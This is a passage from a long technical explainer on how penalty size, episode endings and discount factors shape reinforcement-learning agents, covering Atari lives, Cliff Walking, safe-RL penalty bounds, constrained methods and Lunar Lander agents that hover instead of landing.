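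The effect reverses when the agent expects to lose points. If the next life is worth −5, treating death as the end raises the target from −4.95 to 0, which rewards the agent for dying. Most Atari games give positive rewards, so the hidden penalty usually discourages dying.

Treating the loss of a life as terminal can also speed up learning considerably. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, trained DQN on Breakout and Seaquest with and without this rule. In Breakout, the agent trained with it improved much faster. The agent trained without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, but with much more variation. In Seaquest, a more complex game, the agent trained with the rule did better throughout. Roderick and colleagues considered the rule essential for matching DQN's published performance. They found it hard to imagine a game in which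 losing a life would be the best policy, though Road Runner may be one.

They also raised two objections. In Breakout, a new life begins with whatever bricks the agent has left standing, so the starting state of each supposed episode depends on how well the agent played the previous one, whereas in the standard theory the agent's policy does not affect where an episode starts. The rule also requires a clear signal of failure, which may not exist for a robot in the real world or in a more open-ended game.

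Ending episodes when the agent loses a life seems to have seriously hurt learning in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms where points are scarce. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* compares average scores after 200 million frames for an agent that receives a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. In a version of the game that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, the agent averaged 142.50 points when losing a life ended the episode and 1,127.05 when it didn't. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal. It also gives the same average, 273.70, for both settings in the version without randomness, so either the harm depends on the randomness or one of the figures is a mistake.

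The rule may do harm because it teaches an agent that nothing follows the loss of a life, even when the agent has lives left and can carry on playing. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning research, notes that the agent therefore cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) adds that the rule makes agents averse to risk. That could hold an agent back in a game where progress means entering dangerous rooms. The agent in that paper learned partly from recordings of an expert who kept playing after losing a life, so its training episodes ended only when the game was over or after 50,000 steps.

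### What the end of an episode reveals

An agent can learn a lot about a task from the signal that an episode has ended, even without a penalty. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that an artificial reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout, because an agent that stays alive longer also breaks more bricks. The paper tested whether agents could learn from curiosity alone, so its experiments removed the end-of-episode signal.

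*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports the same precaution in experiments where agents learned from people's comparisons of short clips. The researchers hid both lost lives and the ends of episodes from their Atari agents, although the games still restarted. When a program with access to the true score judged the clips instead of people, the researchers replaced the ends of episodes with an explicit penalty in every game except Pong, and the agents had to learn this penalty.

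*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) separated the effect of the signal from that of the restart by testing an algorithm called A2C on the small game Catch. With the usual signal, A2C scored 0.996 on a normalised scale. When the researchers hid the signal but let the game restart as before, the score fell to 0.0007. Supplying an artificial signal every 29 steps brought it back to 0.992. Since the artificial signal came at fixed intervals, it didn't work by punishing failures in particular. The effect varies between agents and games. Hiding the signal from a different algorithm, Disco, in a simplified version of Breakout reduced its reward rate by only 0.0042.

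### Current recommendations

Machado and colleagues recommend ending Atari episodes only when the game is over. They argue that researchers should give agents as little game-specific information as possible, and that ending episodes on a lost life is of questionable benefit. *Dopamine* follows this advice by default, even though its own tests showed that ending episodes on a lost life improved performance in some of the simpler games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also recommends ending episodes only when the game is over, because telling the agent about lives gives it game-specific information.

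Some researchers still use the older practice. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) presents both endings as options and includes separate results for episodes that end on a lost life. It suggests that ending episodes this way may help an agent learn quickly what death means. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes a variant in which the game continues after a lost life but the learning algorithm records a terminal state, so the agent sees more of the game while still learning from the hidden penalty. The paper compares the two settings on three games and concludes that scores obtained with this life information are not comparable with those obtained without it.

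## Cliff Walking and lava grids: how large a penalty has to be

The hidden penalty for losing a life in an Atari game rises and falls with the agent's skill, but a designer who sets a penalty by hand has to choose one number in advance. That penalty's effect depends on both the task and the learning algorithm. In Cliff Walking, a small textbook grid, two standard algorithms learn different paths under the same penalty.

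### Two paths past the cliff

In Cliff Walking, Example 6.6 in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. In both the book and the Gym version, each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode.

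In Cliff Walking, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge (up one square, right eleven and down one) and returns −13. Going one row higher returns −15, and taking the top row returns −17. An agent that makes no mistakes never falls, and falling on purpose would only waste steps, so the edge path is the best policy whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000,000.

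A learning agent makes mistakes because it has to try things out. Sutton and Barto's agent chooses a random direction on 10% of its steps, so it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off on each step beside the cliff. Over ten such steps, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%. After a fall the agent has to run the same risk again, so it averages about 0.29 falls per episode, or 29 points in penalties. Moving up one row loses the agent 2 points and removes most of that risk.

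The two algorithms are Q-learning and Sarsa. Both store an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step both move that estimate towards a target. Their targets differ in one term:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

Suppose the agent moves right onto the last square above the cliff, two moves from the goal. To keep the sum short, assume its estimates on that square are correct for error-free play: −2 for going right, −4 for going up or left, and −113 for going down, which means a fall and then a new 13-step crossing. The task has no discounting, so the average targets for the move are:

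- Q-learning: −1 + (−2) = −3
- Sarsa: −1 + (0.925 × −2) + (0.05 × −4) + (0.025 × −113) = −5.9

Q-learning assigns a very low value to stepping down into the cliff, but its update uses only the highest-valued action in the next square, so that low value doesn't affect the squares before it. Sarsa's update uses the action the agent actually takes, so it counts the step down as often as it happens. The extra 2.9-point loss then passes back from square to square, and each square along the edge adds its own, until a route through the upper part of the grid has a higher estimated value.

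In Sutton and Barto's graph of 500 episodes, Sarsa's total reward per episode settles at roughly −25 and Q-learning's at roughly −50. Q-learning has found the better path, but it scores lower because its exploratory moves keep taking it off the cliff. If the share of random moves shrank gradually to zero, both algorithms would end up on the edge path. *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), from the University of British Columbia, gives a similar example with a different grid. A Sarsa agent that 80% of the time chooses the action it rates highest learns to avoid a square worth −100, which earns it a lower return than the best policy could.

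The better path depends on whether the agent will keep making random moves after training. Q-learning finds the right policy for an agent that will stop exploring, and Sarsa finds the right one for an agent that will continue. The difference between the two algorithms matters less if the agent's moves are unreliable. The Farama Foundation added an optional slippery mode to Cliff Walking in which the agent sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. Because these slips are part of the environment, Q-learning's estimates include them too, and the size of the penalty starts to affect the best policy.

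### A penalty large enough to rule out failure

The cliff is an easy case because falling gains the agent nothing. In many tasks, the dangerous action yields high reward at first, as when a speeding car covers more ground before it crashes.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out a penalty that outweighs any such gain. They illustrate the problem with a car that is approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop in time but hasn't hit anyone yet. They call such a state irrecoverable because the agent will fail whatever it does next.

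Let every task reward lie between r_min and r_max. Let H be the largest number of steps from a fatal action to the failure it causes, counting the action itself. After the failure, the agent receives −C at every step for ever. The best that an unsafe action can bring is the maximum reward for H steps, followed by −C:

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

The worst that can happen to an agent that stays safe is the minimum reward for ever:

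r_min / (1 − γ)

The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

The paper's definition of H starts counting one step later than its proof does, so anyone who uses that definition should add 1 to H. This changes the result very little when the discount factor is near 1.

Most designers apply a penalty once instead of at every step forever. An endless series of −C penalties has a discounted value of −C / (1 − γ) when the first one is applied, one step after the agent enters the failure state. A single penalty on entry therefore has to exceed γC / (1 − γ), where C is the smallest value the bound allows.

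If γ = 0.99, H = 10 and task rewards lie between 0 and 1, C must exceed 1/0.904 − 1 = 0.106, and the single penalty must exceed 99 × 0.1057 = 10.5. A direct calculation confirms this. Ten steps of reward 1 have a discounted value of 9.56 at the start, and a penalty of 10.47 on the tenth step cancels it, since 10.47 × 0.99⁹ = 9.56.

The table gives the single penalty for other cases, all with γ = 0.99.

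| Steps from fatal action to failure, H | Task rewards between 0 and 1 | Task rewards between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 109.5 |
| 50 | 64.6 | 163.6 |

The penalty has to grow with the delay because the agent can collect more reward before it fails and discounting shrinks a late penalty. The gap between the two columns comes from the same constant offset that made the corridor agent walk into the pit. If every reward is 1 lower, a safe agent may receive −1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of −100, and failure has to be worse than that.

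This is a worst-case bound, and a much smaller penalty may be enough in a given task. Suppose that falling off the cliff in Cliff Walking ended the episode and that γ were 0.99. The rewards lie between −1 and 0 (counting the zeros after the goal) and a fall is immediate, so the bound gives a penalty of 100. But walking from the start to the goal has a discounted return of −12.25, so any penalty above 12.25 would stop the agent from jumping.

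The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Thomas and colleagues trained a program to predict what each action would do, let the agent practise on ten-step predictions, and recalculated C after every episode from the lowest and highest rewards so far. On four simulated walking and running robots, the agent had far fewer failures than several other safe-learning methods and earned comparable returns. Some of that advantage probably comes from the predictions, since the other methods didn't use any.

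Under the theory for imperfect predictions, the agent should assume the worst of several forecasts. In these experiments, Thomas and colleagues found that averaging the forecasts worked better, probably because assuming the worst made the agent too conservative and discouraged exploration.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same argument to agents that learn only from recorded data. These agents can't try an action to see whether it is dangerous, and they may overrate dangerous actions that earned high rewards in the data. The method therefore pushes the estimated return of unsafe and unfamiliar actions below a threshold derived from the highest and lowest rewards an agent could collect before failing.

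### The Minmax penalty

When moves are unreliable, no policy may be able to avoid failure completely. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, therefore call a policy safe if it makes the chance of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe whatever the task rewards are. A 2023 version of their work gave this formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state:

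min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

R_min and R_max are again the lowest and highest task rewards, but C is no longer a penalty. The two new quantities describe the environment:

- D, the diameter, is the longest time an agent could take on average to reach an ending, over all starting squares and all fixed policies that are sure to finish.
- C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For any two fixed policies that are not equally safe, find the square from which their chances of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest difference that any such pair produces.

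A chain of four squares illustrates the formula. From left to right, they are a pit, A, B and a goal. Reaching the goal gives +1, and a step between A and B gives −0.1. If every move succeeds, the longest journey takes two steps, for example from A to the goal, so D = 2. From any square, a policy either always ends safely or never does, so C = 1. The formula gives (−0.1 − 1) × 2 / 1 = −2.2.

If each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.25, an agent that goes right from A and left from B shuttles between them for 4 steps on average before a slip ends the episode, so D = 4. From A, it reaches the goal 43% of the time, while an agent that heads for the nearer ending from each square reaches it only 20% of the time. That gap is the smallest in the chain, so C = 0.23 and the formula gives about −19. Slips make the recommended penalty almost nine times as large because episodes can last longer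 and each choice has less influence on how they end.

The 2023 version also stated a converse, that any milder penalty would make the best policy unsafe. The chain is a counterexample. With reliable moves and no penalty, an agent on A gets 0.9 by walking to the goal and 0 by stepping into the pit. It still walks to the goal with a penalty of 0.5, which is much milder than 2.2. In the slippery chain, going right from both squares is also the best policy even without a penalty. The formula's penalty is large enough, but often far larger than necessary.

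The 2024 version of the theory makes weaker claims. It gives a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty and states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do so in every environment unless P = NP.

Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, avoid the calculation. Their agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. If its estimates run from −3 to 1, the penalty is 4. The rule works with any standard learning algorithm and adds no setting for the designer to tune.

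Taken literally, the rule could raise the penalty repeatedly, because a state from which failure is almost certain is worth roughly minus the penalty. If the penalty is 4 and the highest value is 1, such a state would lower the minimum value to −4 and raise the penalty to 5. An automatic penalty could therefore become larger than the task requires, depending on how often the agent visits such states and how accurately it values them.

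### Lava and hazards

*ROSARL* compares penalties directly in several experiments, including one in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth +1 while avoiding lava, which ends the episode. Each step gives −0.1, and the agent slips with probability 0.25. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with lava rewards from −5 to 0 and averaged the results over 70 runs. Agents trained with small penalties often ended up in the lava, while larger penalties made them safer but slowed learning. An agent that estimated its own penalty was nearly as safe as those with large penalties and learned nearly as fast as those with small ones.

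A plausible reason that learning is slow under a large penalty is that outcomes vary more. If an action leads to lava a quarter of the time, the standard deviation of its outcomes is about 0.2 with a penalty of 0.5 and about 2.2 with a penalty of 5. With the larger penalty, an agent therefore needs about 100 times as many attempts to estimate the action's average outcome equally precisely. The difference between a good route and a slightly longer one is still only 0.1 for each extra step.

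When the agent never slipped, a fairly small penalty was enough to keep it safe. As slips became more likely, the agent learned a larger penalty and took a longer path, but its failure rate still rose. Because it started next to the lava, no penalty could have prevented every failure once slips were possible.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a harder test in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot has to reach a goal without touching marked hazards, and in this version touching one ended the episode. They added their learned penalty to a standard algorithm, TRPO, and compared it with plain TRPO and with two methods that limit failures separately from the reward, each with its limit set to zero. The other three agents earned high returns but often hit hazards, and their short episodes suggest that they rushed for the goal. The agent with the learned penalty failed much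 less often but earned somewhat lower returns, because it took long detours and the reward function gives reward for movement towards the goal.

The agent with the learned penalty lost part of its advantage in the original version of the task, where touching a hazard does not end the episode. It was still the safest agent, but it struggled to earn reward while staying out of the hazards. The theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode, so its guarantees do not apply here. The result also resembles that of the beginner wolf, for which a heavier crash penalty made standing still the best choice.

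### Limiting failures separately

Many researchers think the trouble comes from combining safety and task performance in one number. They prefer to give the agent the usual reward and a separate cost for each failure. The agent then maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. Problems in this form are called constrained Markov decision processes.

One advantage of the limit is that it is easy to interpret. A designer can require that the agent fail in at most 5% of episodes, and doubling the step cost does not change that requirement, although it would weaken a penalty.

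A limit can also produce behaviour that no fixed penalty would make uniquely optimal. In Russell and Norvig's grid, the short route ends at the bad exit 13.5% of the time and the long route 2.6%. Ignoring intermediate policies, an agent that maximises a single return picks one route, and changing the penalty only moves the point at which it switches. If the limit is 5% and time is valuable, the best solution is to take the short route in 22% of episodes and the long route in the rest, because (0.22 × 13.5%) + (0.78 × 2.6%) = 5%.

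Many constrained methods use a penalty internally. A common approach subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the agent exceeds its cost limit and lowering it when the agent is well below the limit. The agent still learns from an ordinary penalty, but the algorithm, rather than the designer, chooses λ.

A limit on expected cost also allows disasters if they are rare. Researchers have often set the limit in Safety Gym to 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, where each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost. An agent could meet this limit by spending every step of one episode in 40 inside a hazard and avoiding hazards in the other 39. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* considers this unacceptable where a single failure would be catastrophic. A limit of zero rules it out in theory, but the constrained agents in the *ROSARL* comparison had that limit and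 still hit hazards.

Penalties can also enforce a limit if the agent can track how much of it is left. Jiang, Mai and colleagues add the cost so far to the agent's state and penalise only episodes that exceed the limit. With a limit of three failures, an episode would be penalised only if it had a fourth. They argue that existing constrained methods rely on estimates of future cost, which can make an agent take too many risks or act too cautiously.

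Another option is to end the episode at the first violation. According to *MOPA*, a task with this rule has the same optimal values as the constrained task it replaces. As with lost lives in Atari, the rule deters an agent only if the agent expects more reward from continuing than from stopping.

Sometimes a person stops the agent, as when a passenger takes over from a self-driving car, and no one can say in advance which states are unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an observer who becomes more likely to intervene as small annoyances add up. The chance of being stopped at a given step is 50% when the accumulated annoyance equals a threshold and 12% when it is 2 points lower. A penalty given at the moment of stopping is attached to the car's last action, though the passenger may have taken over because of ten earlier swerves.

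Their agent instead estimates how much each action contributed to an intervention, learning both from steps where the observer intervened and from steps where the observer did not. It then discounts future rewards more heavily when it is likely to be stopped. In a driving game and several simplified Atari games, this worked considerably better than penalizing the agent directly for being stopped.

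Oh and colleagues use a safety filter instead of penalties or cost limits. The filter is a program that replaces an unsafe action before the agent can carry it out. They prove that an agent trained with a perfect filter eventually earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. In tests on an updated version of Safety Gym, their agents had no violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered agents.

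The proof requires a filter that blocks every action leading towards unavoidable failure and no others. To build one, the designer must know which states are irrecoverable, and for a complicated robot that may be harder than choosing a penalty. Thomas and colleagues ask the designer only to say which states count as failures.

### Penalty size and caution in recent experiments

Penalties can still be necessary when an agent has a safety filter. An agent that never learns about its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions and rely on the filter to correct them, which can make its movements jerky. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested several remedies, including a penalty for breaking a constraint and a penalty for needing a correction. Among agents with standard training, a violation penalty of 0.1 worked better than 0, 0.01 or 1, so increasing the penalty helped only up to a point.

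Agents that trained with the filter and received a penalty for each correction earned returns up to 2.0% higher than with the best violation penalty and up to 7.3% higher than with no violation penalty. The larger gain was in speed. The fastest of these agents reached 80% of its final performance seven times sooner than the fastest agent with standard training. Only 0.22% of training steps in that agent's group broke a constraint.

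Researchers still often choose penalties by trying values far apart. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents that lose either 1 point or 1,000 points for each step in an unsafe state. In a simulated quadrotor drone task, the penalised agents began with a policy that could already follow the required path, to avoid poor early exploration. That is a fairer test of penalties, for the same reason that a large crash penalty suits a wolf that can already steer around boulders.

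Constrained methods have a related problem. After breaking the limit, an agent may return to safety slowly or give up more reward than it needs to. *CSPO* (2026) reports a constrained method that, in navigation and walking tasks, recovers faster and keeps more reward than either penalties or methods with an adjustable λ.

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe a "safety paradox" in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of failure, so the agent's estimate of where danger begins gets worse, which in turn makes the policy less safe. A heavy penalty could cause the same problem by keeping an agent so far from a hazard that it never learns where the hazard's edge is.

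*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* uses excessive caution as a deliberate defence against specification gaming. Its agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is large. Suppose that familiar behaviour earns 0.9 and that an untried trick might earn 1. If the agent assigns probability p to getting −L instead, the trick is worth trying only when (1 − p) − pL > 0.9, or p < 0.1 / (1 + L). With L = 99, assigning a 0.1% chance to −L is enough to keep the agent from trying the trick.

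Such an agent might never try anything new, so the method includes a trusted mentor, who takes control whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold. The mentor also guides exploration, but less and less often. The paper proves that the agent's average performance eventually catches up with its best mentor's, although the agent never receives the penalty.

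## Lunar Lander: a crash penalty of 100 and the agent that hovers

A heavy penalty can keep an agent from trying for its goal in Lunar Lander, as it can in FrozenLake. In this Gym task, the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad, and it gets +100 for landing and −100 for crashing. Yet several people who trained agents on the task watched them fly down towards the pad and then hover until time ran out.

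At each step the agent can do nothing, fire one of two side engines, or fire the main engine, which pushes the craft upwards. A second version of the task also lets it set the throttle. The simulation runs at 50 steps per second, so the limit of 1,000 steps allows 20 seconds of flight. An episode ends sooner if the craft's body touches the ground, or if the craft comes to rest or drifts off either side of the screen, but not if it flies off the top.

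Researchers still use the task with its original rewards. For example, *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026) trains its comparison methods on them. The program is public, so anyone can calculate the reward an agent gets for hovering.

### The reward in the source code

After each step, *lunar_lander.py* computes a score for the craft's situation:

score = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × legs on the ground

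The program measures horizontal distance in half-widths of the screen, vertical distance in half-heights and tilt in radians. The reward for an ordinary step is the change in this score, minus 0.3 if the main engine fired at full power and 0.03 if a side engine did. Rewarding the change in score is close to the kind of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, but it omits the discount factor.

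The agent cannot collect points by circling, because it receives only changes in the score. It loses any points it gained by drifting towards the pad when it drifts back, and it burns fuel both ways.

On the last step, the program sets the reward to −100 for a crash or for leaving the screen, and to +100 for coming to rest. The Farama Foundation's documentation calls these amounts "additional", but in the code they replace that step's shaping and fuel terms. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) also describes them as a replacement.

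Whether the final reward replaces the usual one or is added to it hardly matters for a landing, since the score of a craft at rest is no longer changing, but it can matter a great deal for a crash. A craft falling at a speed of 0.6 in the program's units has a score 60 points lower than a stationary one. If the ground stopped it in a single step and the program added −100 to the usual reward, the agent would regain those 60 points and lose only about 40 on impact. Because the program replaces the usual reward, the agent loses the full 100.

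The +100 does not depend on where the craft comes to rest. A craft that settles halfway between the pad and the edge of the screen still gets it, and loses only 50 points of shaping reward compared with one that lands on target.

These values give a rough total for a good landing. The craft starts 1.41 units above the pad, which puts its score at −141, and a random push at the start lowers the score by about another 50 on average. The score is about +20 when the craft is at rest on the pad with both legs down. The agent therefore collects about 210 points from shaping and 100 for landing. According to a comment in the code, a simple hand-written controller loses about 30 points to fuel, which leaves a return of about 280.

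Measured scores are consistent with this. In *Lunar Lander using Continuous Control*, Odendaal reports an average of 290 for the hand-written controller and between 245 and 264 for trained agents. In *Deep Q-Learning on Lunar Lander Game*, Yu (2019) expected a maximum of about 260 from the documentation but saw episodes above 310. The random push probably explains the difference, because a strong one lowers the starting score by almost 100 points, which the agent regains by slowing down.

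### Hovering compared with crashing

Suppose an agent is holding its position above the pad but has not learned to land. It can keep hovering or crash. The score does not change while the craft stays still, so the only reward is the fuel penalty. If the main engine fires at every step and γ = 0.99, hovering forever gives a total discounted penalty of 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 30, by the same formula as the endless pause in Tetris.

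An immediate crash carries a penalty of 100. Hovering indefinitely, at a penalty of 0.3 per step, adds up to a discounted penalty of 0.3 / (1 − γ), which equals 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.997. Hovering is therefore better than an immediate crash when γ is below 0.997, and worse when it is above.

This overstates the fuel penalty, because a craft with its main engine always on would climb. A steady hover needs the engine on about 57% of the time, based on the craft's mass, gravity and engine force in the source code. The average fuel penalty is then 0.172 per step, and the tipping point moves to γ = 0.9983. An agent that can set the throttle could run the engine continuously at 57% power for the same penalty.

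The table shows how both comparisons depend on the discount factor. The last column gives the discounted weight of a crash 200 steps (four seconds) away.

| Discount factor | Hovering for ever, engine always on | Hovering for ever, engine on 57% of the time | Crash now | Crash after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −30 | −17 | −100 | −13 |
| 0.995 | −60 | −34 | −100 | −37 |
| 0.997 | −100 | −57 | −100 | −55 |
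| 0.999 | −300 | −172 | −100 | −82 |
| none, 1,000 steps | −300 | −172 | −100 | −100 |

With γ = 0.99, even an agent that is certain to crash gains by delaying the crash. If it hovers for 200 steps first, it loses about 15 points to discounted fuel penalties and 13 to the discounted crash penalty, for a total of 28 instead of the 100 it would lose by crashing immediately.

Without discounting, hovering for a whole episode loses more points than crashing. Once fewer than about 580 steps remain, however, the fuel penalty for hovering until the time limit is less than the 100-point crash penalty. The agent cannot use this directly because its observation does not include the time.

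The comparison leaves out the shaping points that a craft loses, and never regains, as it picks up speed dropping out of a hover. An agent that crashes therefore loses somewhat more than 100 points in total, and the true tipping points are slightly closer to 1.

### Why hovering is a failure of learning

An agent that can land should never hover for long, because landing earns +100 and each step of delay burns fuel and, with discounting, shrinks the bonus. With γ = 0.99, landing 100 steps from now is worth 37 points before subtracting the fuel penalty, while hovering forever is worth −17.

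For an agent that lands only some of the time, the choice depends on its success rate. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, that descending burns fuel as fast as hovering, and that the shaping points are small enough to ignore. With γ = 0.99, the attempt is worth making if

100p − 100(1 − p) > −17,

which means that p must exceed about 41%. If fuel were free, p would have to exceed 50%, so the fuel cost gives the agent a modest push towards the ground.

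Hovering is therefore more like the wolf's crash into the boulder than the pause in Tetris, because more training can fix it. The reward values still matter because they determine how skilled the agent must become before landing seems worth attempting.

### Reports of hovering

The best description of the hovering is in *Project 2* (Lee, 2019), a course report from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Lee trained a DQN agent for 2,500 episodes, using the first 500 only to fill its replay memory, a store of past steps that the algorithm samples at random to learn from. The agent went through a stage of hovering over the pad without coming down before its return jumped above 200 at around episode 1,200.

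Lee printed the reward at every step to find out why the agent hovered. The replay memory contained many crashes and no landings, so all its evidence suggested that touching the ground was bad. Because the agent had also learned from the shaping rewards to approach the pad and slow down, it hovered just above the ground.

Lee adds that the agent could gain more reward from small movements near the pad than it lost by using fuel. The source code makes this unlikely, because the agent loses any shaping points it gained by moving one way when it moves back. Even without such a gain, hovering would score better than crashing, because at Lee's discount factor of 0.995 the total fuel penalty was far smaller than the crash penalty.

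Dornala's *A Deep Q Learning Experiment*, another report for a Georgia Tech course, includes training curves in which many episodes last the full 1,000 steps. Dornala interprets these episodes as the agent hovering, burning fuel to avoid the large crash penalty. The agent's score settled slightly below 100.

That score suggests that the agent was not hovering in some of the long episodes. An agent that flies from the start to a point just above the pad gains about 170 points from shaping, then loses roughly as much to fuel penalties if it hovers until the time limit, so its return should be near zero. An average close to 100 must include some better episodes. In some of these the craft may have landed normally, and in others it may have been on the ground with its side engines still firing, which stops it from coming to rest.

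Hoang's *Solving Lunar Lander with Deep Q-Network* describes an agent that kept firing left and right after touching down to correct its position, and sometimes slid down a slope as a result. Episode length alone therefore cannot show that an agent hovered.

Hoang also gives the only figure for how often the agent hovers. In tests with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.005, the craft failed to reach the ground in time in more than half of the episodes, though some of these may have been slow descents cut off by the 500-step limit. A histogram of returns during the training of Hoang's best agent has two peaks, which Hoang attributes to the agent learning to hover and then learning to land on target.

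The evidence shows that hovering happens and is often a stage on the way to landing. Three people saw it with their own programs. But all three wrote course reports, each describing a small number of training runs, and none counted hovering separately from other ways of running out of time. Their reports therefore don't show what share of agents hover or for how long.

### The discount factor in practice

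Results with high discount factors differ across the same reports. Lee's agent failed to learn within 2,500 episodes with γ = 0.999. Lee suggests that looking so far ahead makes the crash penalty outweigh everything else, so the agent hovers forever. Yu also found that 0.999 failed, while 0.99 and 0.995 worked well. But Hoang got the best results with 0.999, and the agents that learned with that value needed fewer episodes than those that learned with 0.99.

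The reward values do not support Lee's explanation. A higher discount factor gives more weight to a distant crash, but also to the landing bonus and to all the fuel that hovering would burn. At 0.999, hovering forever loses 172 points, more than crashing immediately. An agent that hovered under that discount factor would be misestimating its returns.

Slow or unstable learning is a more likely cause. With γ = 0.999, an agent's estimate for one state depends on rewards up to about 1,000 steps later, and errors can build up because each estimate is calculated from the next state's estimate. Hoang's success shows that the reward function itself does not prevent learning at this value. In Hoang's tests, an agent with γ = 0.99 ran out of time in more than half of its episodes, while one with the same learning rate and γ = 0.999 reached the ground but kept adjusting its position. The difference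 is in the direction the fuel calculation predicts, although two agents are weak evidence.

Low discount factors fail for a simpler reason, which is that they shrink the penalty for a distant crash. With γ = 0.9, a crash 30 steps away counts as only −4, and one 100 steps away counts as almost nothing. By the time the penalty is large enough to affect the agent's choices, the craft may be falling too fast to stop. Hoang's agents with γ = 0.9 crashed almost every time and never scored above −100. Yu's agents failed at 0.96 and below.

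### How agents get past hovering

An agent has to land by accident before it can learn that landing brings a reward, and purely random actions almost never produce a landing. Hoang ran 1,000 episodes with random actions. All of them failed, most within about 100 steps, and the average return was −232.

A hovering agent has a better chance of landing because it is already close to the pad, upright and slow. Lee's agent kept taking random actions at least 10% of the time, and eventually some of them left the engine off long enough for the craft to settle. One missed burn is rarely enough, since it changes the craft's speed only slightly and the next burn can correct it. This may help explain why the hovering stage lasted hundreds of episodes.

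After the first landing, the +100 enters the replay memory. The agent had been predicting a poor result from descending, so the large prediction error changes its estimates quickly. Hovering keeps the agent in a position to discover landing, which crashing early does not. Lee considers hovering a necessary step towards solving the task, but one person's experiments are not enough to establish that.

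The agent had landed often enough to learn that landing brought reward, but not often enough to choose it reliably, so Dornala looked for ways to help it learn more from those landings. Switching to double Q-learning, a variant of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate returns, raised the average score from just under 100 to about 170, although many episodes still lasted 1,000 steps. Dornala then added extra copies of every step with a positive reward to the replay memory, so that the algorithm would sample landings more often. The average test score rose to about 199, then to about 221 after further tuning.

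Neither change altered the reward function, which supports the view that the hovering came from poor learning. The drawback of saving extra copies is that it also multiplies the small shaping rewards for approaching the pad and gives the algorithm a sample that looks better than its actual experience.

The time limit gives the agent a fresh start after 20 seconds but carries no penalty. A program that treats it as a real ending overestimates the value of hovering, because the target for the last step becomes about −0.2 instead of −17, the value of hovering forever when γ = 0.99.

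### Changing the crash penalty

No published experiment appears to vary the crash penalty while holding the other rewards fixed, but the calculation for a partly skilled agent suggests what one might find. If the crash penalty is P, and again γ = 0.99, landing is worth attempting when the success rate exceeds (P − 17) / (P + 100).

| Crash penalty | Success rate needed before landing beats hovering |
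|---|---|
| 10 | any |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 300 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 89% |

A penalty below 17 would remove the reason to hover, but an agent that could not land would then score higher by crashing at once. It would get little practice near the pad, like the wolf that died after two seconds. With a penalty of 1,000, an agent would have to land very reliably before it was worth trying to land at all.

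Two studies come close to the missing experiment. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) uses a program to adjust the weights for distance, leg contact, speed and tilt while keeping the relative weights of the fuel penalty and the final reward fixed. The crash penalty and the landing bonus therefore grow or shrink together relative to the shaping rewards, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the crash penalty.

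In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners with advanced degrees control of all eight weights, including the one for crashing, and asked them to match an expert's preferences. The expert had picked the better flight in each of 15 pairs of video clips. The participants could see the return their weights gave each flight, and six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall.

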